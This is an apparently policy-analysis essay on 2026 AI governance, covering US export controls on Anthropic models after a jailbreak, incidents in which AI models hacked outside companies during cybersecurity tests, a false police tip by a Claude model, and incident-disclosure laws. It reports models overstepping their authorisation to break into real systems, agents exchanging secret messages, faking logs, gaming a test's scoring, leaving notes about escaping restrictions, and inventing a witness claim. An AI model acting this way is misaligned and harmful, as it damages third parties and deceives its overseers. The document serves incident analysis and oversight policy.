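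Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, still considers the legal theory plausible. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers might qualify if they helped someone build or run hacking tools. But Lutnick restricted both models entirely, including their help with tax returns and poetry.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds: a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities give some factual basis for using the regulation, but says that applying it to every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose, is unprecedented.

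No court has decided whether the department had the power to impose these controls. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The government can therefore use the same legal theory again, and the next company to receive such a letter will not know whether it is lawful.

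### What the shutdown cost users

Nobody has published a total. Anthropic called Fable 5 a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but it had been on sale for three days, and far fewer people can have come to depend on it in that time. Most could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8. Legion said in its lawsuit that each day without Fable disrupted its product and operations, but no judge tested that claim.

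Nearly all the work that stopped was probably harmless. According to early company data reported in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), at least 95% of Fable sessions never needed to switch to the older model. Businesses also had to search their systems for anything that sent requests to the two models automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, recommended checking sales platforms and programming tools and finding out which foreign employees could reach the models through them.

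The loss to defenders may matter more. The approved organisations went without Mythos 5 for two weeks. If a comparable open-weight model appears in about four months, as one did after Claude Mythos Preview, a two-week interruption uses up more than a tenth of the time defenders have. They could presumably still use Mythos Preview, so they did not lose all of that time. Foreign members of Glasswing waited longer. On 30 June, after the controls had ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore their access.

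### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick lifted the controls in return for three commitments, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists from a letter that Reuters saw:

- Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for the government to raise them.
- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
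- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that he could bring the restrictions back if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The filter sometimes flags ordinary programming and debugging as hacking, so the settlement left users with a somewhat less useful product.

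The company also publicly promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with the testing, and provide computing power for government research. When it found a serious jailbreak, it would tell the government quickly and share the new safeguards for independent testing. Most of these promises had little to do with the flaw that Amazon reported. Ten days before the letter, the president had invited companies to share new models voluntarily, and the dispute over one jailbreak led the company to make a broad commitment to do so.

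### The limit on GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day the government partly lifted the controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies instead of the public. It had been showing the model to officials for a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had thought it might need to stagger the release but had not expected to need government approval for each customer.

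OpenAI had received a request, with no letter or threat of penalties. It complied, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the public and from defenders. The company also said the strongest version had found the building blocks of attacks on two browsers but had not produced a complete working attack on its own.

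The request did much less damage than the order because nobody had built a product on GPT-5.6 yet, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw models from paying customers overnight. Officials had also seen Fable 5 before its release, so OpenAI's consultation with them does not fully explain the difference. They learned of Amazon's finding only after the launch, when any restriction was bound to be disruptive.

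### Security or politics?

Lutnick cited an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The White House also worried that Chinese companies would distill them, according to Semafor. The later allegation about Kimi K3 suggests that this worry was plausible. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official told Lawrence (2026) that Anthropic's reaction to the warning had led to the controls.

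Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave nobody a new capability. When it tested other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If Anthropic is right, a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same help from a Chinese model such as Kimi.

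The company also said it had deliberately set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would reach only material unlikely to be dangerous. According to the company, Amazon's technique reached only material within this safety margin.

Anthropic had a great deal to lose, so others need to check its tests. But more than 80 security executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they did not dispute that the models could write working attacks, only that this ability was unique. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The technical evidence mostly favours Anthropic. Officials could not be sure of this on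 the first afternoon, so a brief pause while CAISI repeated the comparison would have been reasonable, but eighteen days is much harder to justify.

Many people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), he also finds it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while keeping the best models from Britain. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic instead, saying a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it.

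Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. His denial has some support, because the government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had no such dispute. Politics may have made officials less patient with Anthropic, but they had a plausible security reason to act, and the public evidence does not show how much each contributed.

Anthropic accepted government power over releases in principle. Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for compulsory testing by outside experts, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that the tests showed to be unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement on 12 June, the company asked for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".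 It warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release a new model, because nobody knows how to prevent all such jailbreaks.

### A fast tool without published criteria

Unlike any voluntary arrangement, the letter took effect in hours and Anthropic could not refuse it. It was fast partly because it skipped review by other departments. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. In the same testimony, he denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive was the basis for the decision. Skipping those reviews for a few days makes sense in an emergency, but officials could have carried them out during the two weeks that followed.

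The government has never published the standard it applied. Four members of Congress from both parties put twelve questions to Lutnick on 18 June in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them, and what Anthropic would have to do to end the restrictions. Any other developer would need answers to these questions to avoid similar restrictions.

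Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started drafting a standard for judging jailbreaks. It would score each one on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. The four measures are sensible, but CAISI should do the scoring because the companies have an interest in lenient scores.

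The controls were also too narrow because Lutnick restricted two models by name. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the action, points to reports that Anthropic finished training a successor to Mythos in late June and that the controls did not cover it. Foreign employees who could not use Mythos 5 might then have been free to use a stronger model. The department could fix this by publishing a control based on what a model can do, as Mayer Brown suggests. This would cover successors and competing models, and developers would know in advance which models are restricted.

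Even a well-written control would have drawbacks. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict rules push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, as happened with satellites and encryption, while loose rules let technology reach China and Russia. Some European lawmakers called the June order a "kill switch" and a reason to build their own AI. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that nobody should read the order as a deliberate move against Europe. He is probably right about the intention, but a European bank that relies on an American model has to plan for losing access to it, whatever the reason.

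The controls may have their main lasting effect on companies that never received a letter. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

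## Models that broke into outside companies during tests

On 16 July 2026, about two weeks after the US government lifted its export controls on Anthropic, Hugging Face, an American company that runs a public library of AI models and datasets, announced that an AI system had broken into its servers. It did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models had broken in after leaving the environment where it was testing their hacking skills.

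### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the attack through a language model that sorts its security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the holes, began replacing passwords and keys, and reported the attack to law enforcement. The speed and number of the actions suggested an AI agent. Hugging Face thought the agent might be a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight model without restrictions, and both guesses implied that a person was behind the attack.

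On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, staff then found Hugging Face passwords among files that the models had stored online. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords because of the attack. The main break-in had taken place between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI took about a week to learn that its models were involved.

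According to OpenAI, the models ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also took passwords and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had also entered four accounts on other services. Hugging Face found no sign that the models and datasets it offers to the public had been tampered with. Such tampering could have spread the damage to everyone who downloads them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the models could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own internal systems, though the company says its customers' data was safe.

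Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, because the filters on commercial models could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone preparing one. The company used GLM-5.2 to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Running the model on its own computers also kept the stolen passwords in those records from leaving the company. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out the irony that an American company needed a Chinese model to defend itself against an American one.

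Schneier used this episode to argue against restricting strong models, but Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards. It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders. Other companies will need approval in advance, because they won't have time to apply during an attack.

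### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's August review found that the trouble had started in May. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and accessing the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

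On 4 July the agents overloaded a shared internal service until it failed. Security staff repaired it, but the people leading the response did not know about the messages or understand their significance, and testing resumed on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later. OpenAI therefore had about six weeks' warning from the first sighting and two weeks' warning from the June alert.

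OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report published the same day says only that they "could have". OpenAI already used software to check the written reasoning of many of its models for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

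OpenAI also let in outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at the company and examined events from 26 June to 13 July. Those dates cover the break-in well but leave out the sighting in May and the week in which OpenAI did not know what its models had done. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of those periods.

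### A danger created by the test itself

Developers switch off many safeguards during a hacking test to find out the most a model can do, so the test combined a very capable model with unusually weak safeguards. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The company had trained its models to be persistent, and gave some of them far more computing power per task than any customer gets.

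About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The outside investigators told Forlini that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks properly. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could pass off those answers as legitimate. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how a model had reached its answer.

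Researchers had warned for years that something like this might happen (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI ran the test because it expected its models to be good at hacking, but it did not foresee that the test itself could cause the kind of damage it was meant to help prevent. No malicious person was involved, whereas most plans for dealing with dangerous AI assume that someone with bad intentions gets hold of a model, so officials look for suspicious customers, thieves and foreign spies. The model that did most of the damage was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, so a government review tied to release would probably not have covered it.

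Governments that want more testing before release face the same hazard. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that UK AISI reported an incident of its own on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Testing should continue, because an untested model may be more dangerous still, but testers need to treat a hacking test as hazardous even when every target in it is fictional.

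### Anthropic's four incidents

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. It looked through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the tests were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration mistake left them connected. Anthropic had told the models that everything they could reach was part of a simulation without internet access. The two victims it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

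In the incident that Anthropic considered most harmful, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but continued, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's passwords to get further into its systems. An internal research model broke into a third company, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

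On 30 July Anthropic judged these cases closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. It thought the models had been misinformed and that the newest one had behaved best. Anthropic reversed this judgment in an assessment published on 9 September, which said that the models had dismissed strong evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The company added that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

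The later assessment rests on better evidence. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model usually continued until the signs were unambiguous. The research model kept attacking in most of its replays, which Anthropic ran the same way, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Claude models worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done.

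While gathering records for METR, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It admits that its tests before release "did not anticipate" these incidents. One of its new monitoring tools would still have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the tool to classify the environment as simulated.

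### Meta, Google and a shared supplier

Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. It did not name the company. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called the statement "very brief and vague". Meta promised Fortune (2026) a full account after its investigation.

Google's case took longer to become public. Its Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May, and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of this at the end of July. Google decided it did not need to tell the public. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Google's explanation that the models had caused no harm and had stopped each time they identified the target as real. Google confirmed the incidents in September, after the Wall Street Journal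 asked about them.

A company that decides for itself whether to publicize its break-in has an obvious interest in keeping quiet, and other developers could have used the warning. Google may still be right that the incident did little damage. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that the models reportedly took no information.

All three developers had used the same testing firm, Irregular, which told Reuters that Meta's incident was the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Because one supplier's mistake can affect several competing developers, a regulator could reduce the risk considerably by setting standards for a small number of testing firms. In a letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator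 Blunt Rochester (2026) calls for federal testing standards, rules on containment and a duty to disclose.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by Claude models on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the models had exploited flaws in outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data that its owners sell.

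In the best-known case, which involved no hacking, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model came to a police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. It wrote that it remembered "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not thought to forbid filling in forms.

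A spam filter caught the false tip before it reached detectives, according to Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour. The harm depended more on where the model was allowed to act than on how capable it was. Haiku 4.5 is far less capable than Mythos 5, so a rule that covered only the strongest models would not have applied to this incident.

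### What companies can keep to themselves

In most of these cases the public found out long after the event:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three | from April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | 9 September |
| Google | May | end of July | September |

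OpenAI was the quickest to disclose, but it had the least choice, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, called the police, and held evidence that pointed to OpenAI. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who argues that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that hurt others than incidents confined to their own systems. The known cases may therefore be a small share of the total.

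Some evidence supports this. CNAS cites an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. It also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about escaping the company's restrictions. Both accounts reached the public only through the press, and neither indicates how serious the events were. But OpenAI's own report supports the general point, describing weeks of misbehaviour inside the company's systems that outsiders would probably never have heard of if the models had not broken into Hugging Face.

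Even an honest company can report only the incidents it has looked for. Anthropic found its first three because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, and the fourth had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A government that relies on voluntary reports will receive the most from the companies that search hardest, and could wrongly conclude that those companies have the most dangerous models.

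### Loss of control or negligence?

CNAS sees the Hugging Face attack as a warning that AI is becoming harder to control. No human directed the models, and nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably pursue what its developers intend. CNAS expects this kind of failure to cause more damage as models improve.

Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies attributes the attack to human decisions rather than treating it as something that happened to OpenAI. In The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (2026), she writes that people lowered the models' safety limits, designed the testing environment and supplied the tool through which the models reached the internet, and that each decision was "reviewable and preventable". *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the security specialists at SANS Internet Storm Center, makes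 a similar point, finding mostly old lessons in the incident, such as isolating untrusted programs and protecting passwords.

The missed warnings strongly support Siskind's view, as does a test OpenAI ran afterwards, in which its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when given the instructions and software that ordinary customers get. But negligence does not explain why the models attacked. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and did it anyway, while others refused to join in. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The setup was the same, so the difference must come from the models. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's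 *OpenAI*.

Both sides want stronger federal oversight, but their explanations call for different kinds. If the cause is negligence, the government can require secure test environments, inspect them, and make each company give someone the authority and duty to stop a test. Engineers know how to do most of this work, and it would probably have prevented the incidents caused by Irregular's mistake. The government can also punish companies that ignore warnings. The Alabama attorney general has already subpoenaed OpenAI, and Axios reports that other states have asked the company to preserve its documents.

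If the cause is a lack of control over the models, stronger containment will help only until a model finds a way around it. OpenAI had tested its environment, and the attack still happened. In that case, the government would need to know how models behave inside companies, and developers would have to show that a model itself had improved before they resumed work on it. CNAS wants officials to review powerful internal models. It also wants more money for CAISI and assurance that competition law allows developers to work together on alignment. It supports mandatory incident reporting, which Congress is considering.

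Rules against negligence should come first, because they are easier to write and enforce. But the reporting duty should follow CNAS's reading and include misbehaviour that hurts nobody outside the company. A duty limited to outside harm might not have covered the messages that OpenAI's staff saw in May or the alert of 27 June, which were the best chances to stop the attack.

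## Disclosure laws and the White House accord

California already had an incident-reporting law when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but it did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the governor's emergency office, told a state hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI voluntarily disclosed it.

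### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year before signing it, he had vetoed a stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they respond to that risk, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets and security details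 if they describe what they removed and why.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts lives in imminent danger, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gets into a model's parameters without permission, and this causes death or injury.
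- A catastrophe happens, meaning that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

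A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a frontier model's parameters, and the developer would normally not have to report it unless someone got hurt, which is probably the law's worst gap for national security.

The fourth category might have covered the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes only deception in tests designed to provoke it, and OpenAI was testing hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it says it covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. Still, the deception would count only if it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, and the state's emergency office evidently did not think it did.

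SB 53 gives officials some information about the models that developers use internally. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The requirement is close to the regular report to the federal government that the America First Policy Institute proposed. But the law's revenue test probably excludes Safe Superintelligence, one of the companies the institute was worried about, which has never released a model.

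The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the protected group.

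Only California's attorney general can sue under the state's new AI safety law, and only large developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that breaks its own published framework also violates the law. In February 2026, a watchdog group tried to use this rule against OpenAI, accusing it of breaking its safety commitments by releasing a new coding model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, called the case a possible first test of the law.

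Nobody outside the state government can tell how many reports have arrived, because the law exempts the reports from public-records requests. The first annual summary, with names removed, is due in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating the OpenAI attack.

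OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI would count only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but probably not the messages between agents that OpenAI's staff saw in May. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop further AI safety rules, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026).

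*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with many contributors, defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence. Legislating early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected, so the law has companies design their own precautions and disclose them. The report says California still needs to build up independent testing and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The contributors know the subject well, but not all are outsiders, and some have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or California's emergency office. Their defence of the law is reasonable, but California has so far relied much more on trust than on verification, as SB 53 gives no official the right to inspect a company or test a model.

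### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, after negotiations that brought it much closer to California's law. The act uses the same thresholds and four kinds of incident as California's law, so it has the same gap for stolen models.

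Its deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. The clock starts when a developer determines that an incident has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe so, so a company cannot put off the deadline by taking weeks to reach a formal conclusion. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. Large developers must register with the office, name their main owners if they are privately held, and share its costs. They must report on internal models quarterly unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office may pass those reports to other governments, while California's law expressly allows this only for incident and employee reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the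 office can also add reporting requirements by regulation. The office could use that power to ask for more detail after an incident without waiting for the legislature.

The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the negotiators also dropped outside audits.

So far New York has only prepared to enforce the RAISE Act. In September 2026, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire at the state's new AI oversight office (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Registration opened on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a team to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). A similar Illinois law also takes effect in 2027.

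### Europe's rules for models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold one-tenth as high as the American ones. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", and the European Commission can designate other models. DeepSeek's V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴, would still fall below this threshold. The act applies regardless of the developer's revenue and covers foreign companies that put a model on the European market.

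A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns that phrase into deadlines:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
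- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's parameters
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that refuse must show in some other way that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories send the Commission their safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries where needed to reduce risk.

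The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until August 2026. Companies with models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The most visible result so far is the list of companies that signed the code. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

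| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same, for models developed, released or operating in New York | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations on the EU market, and of others the Commission designates |
| What they must publish | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Same | Summaries, where needed |
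| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Internal models | Confidential risk summaries, usually quarterly | Same | Code covers risks before release, but a model never meant for the market may escape |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who work on serious safety risks | No section of its own | General EU whistleblower rules |
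| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |

### An unreleased model damages another company

Suppose a large American developer discovers on Monday 1 February 2027 that an unreleased model has broken into another company's computer systems during a test. The model stole passwords and wiped several databases, which will cost $20 million to repair. Nobody was hurt. The model exceeded both compute thresholds, and the developer does some of its work in New York.

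In California, the developer probably doesn't have to report the attack to anyone, because the damage is 2% of the amount that counts as a catastrophe and nobody was killed or injured. If the model also deceived the developer in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe, the developer would have to report it by 16 February. The developer might mention the attack in its next quarterly summary, but only if it treats the test as internal use and has assessed the catastrophic risk. The same is true in New York, except that any report would be due by 4 February.

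The European rules are stricter about the attack. A company that has signed the code would have until 6 February to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but this duty is clear only if the model is on the European market or on its way there. If the company built the model purely for its own research, the act may not apply.

None of the three requires the developer to tell the victim, but data breach laws in California and many other places may require the victim to tell its own customers about the stolen data.

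If the wiped databases belong to a hospital and a patient dies as a result, the developer must report by 16 February in California and 4 February in New York. If the European rules apply, it has until 11 February, or 3 February if the attack also did serious and irreversible damage to critical infrastructure. But the developer could have learned the same things about its model from the harmless version of the attack and acted on them before anyone died.

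*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that mandatory disclosure is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for requiring disclosure rather than dictating technical measures. It does not justify defining incidents so narrowly, because officials can learn a lot from a report on a near miss, and filing one places little burden on the developer.

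### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four commitments:

- Each company will have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. It should also make sure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
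- An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors will receive reports from all of them and make sure that the company acts on what they find.

The accord is about a page long. In December the White House added deadlines, which Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors should therefore be in place a month before the common standards they will audit against. This is awkward but workable, because they can spend that month learning how the companies operate.

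A company that misses these dates faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, the president's adviser, credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. The administration's best argument is speed, since six rivals agreed to audits in a single document and are supposed to have auditors three months later. Congress has passed no comparable law. The accord also covers internal models from the start of training, which Executive Order 14409 does not clearly do, and it allows for later laws.

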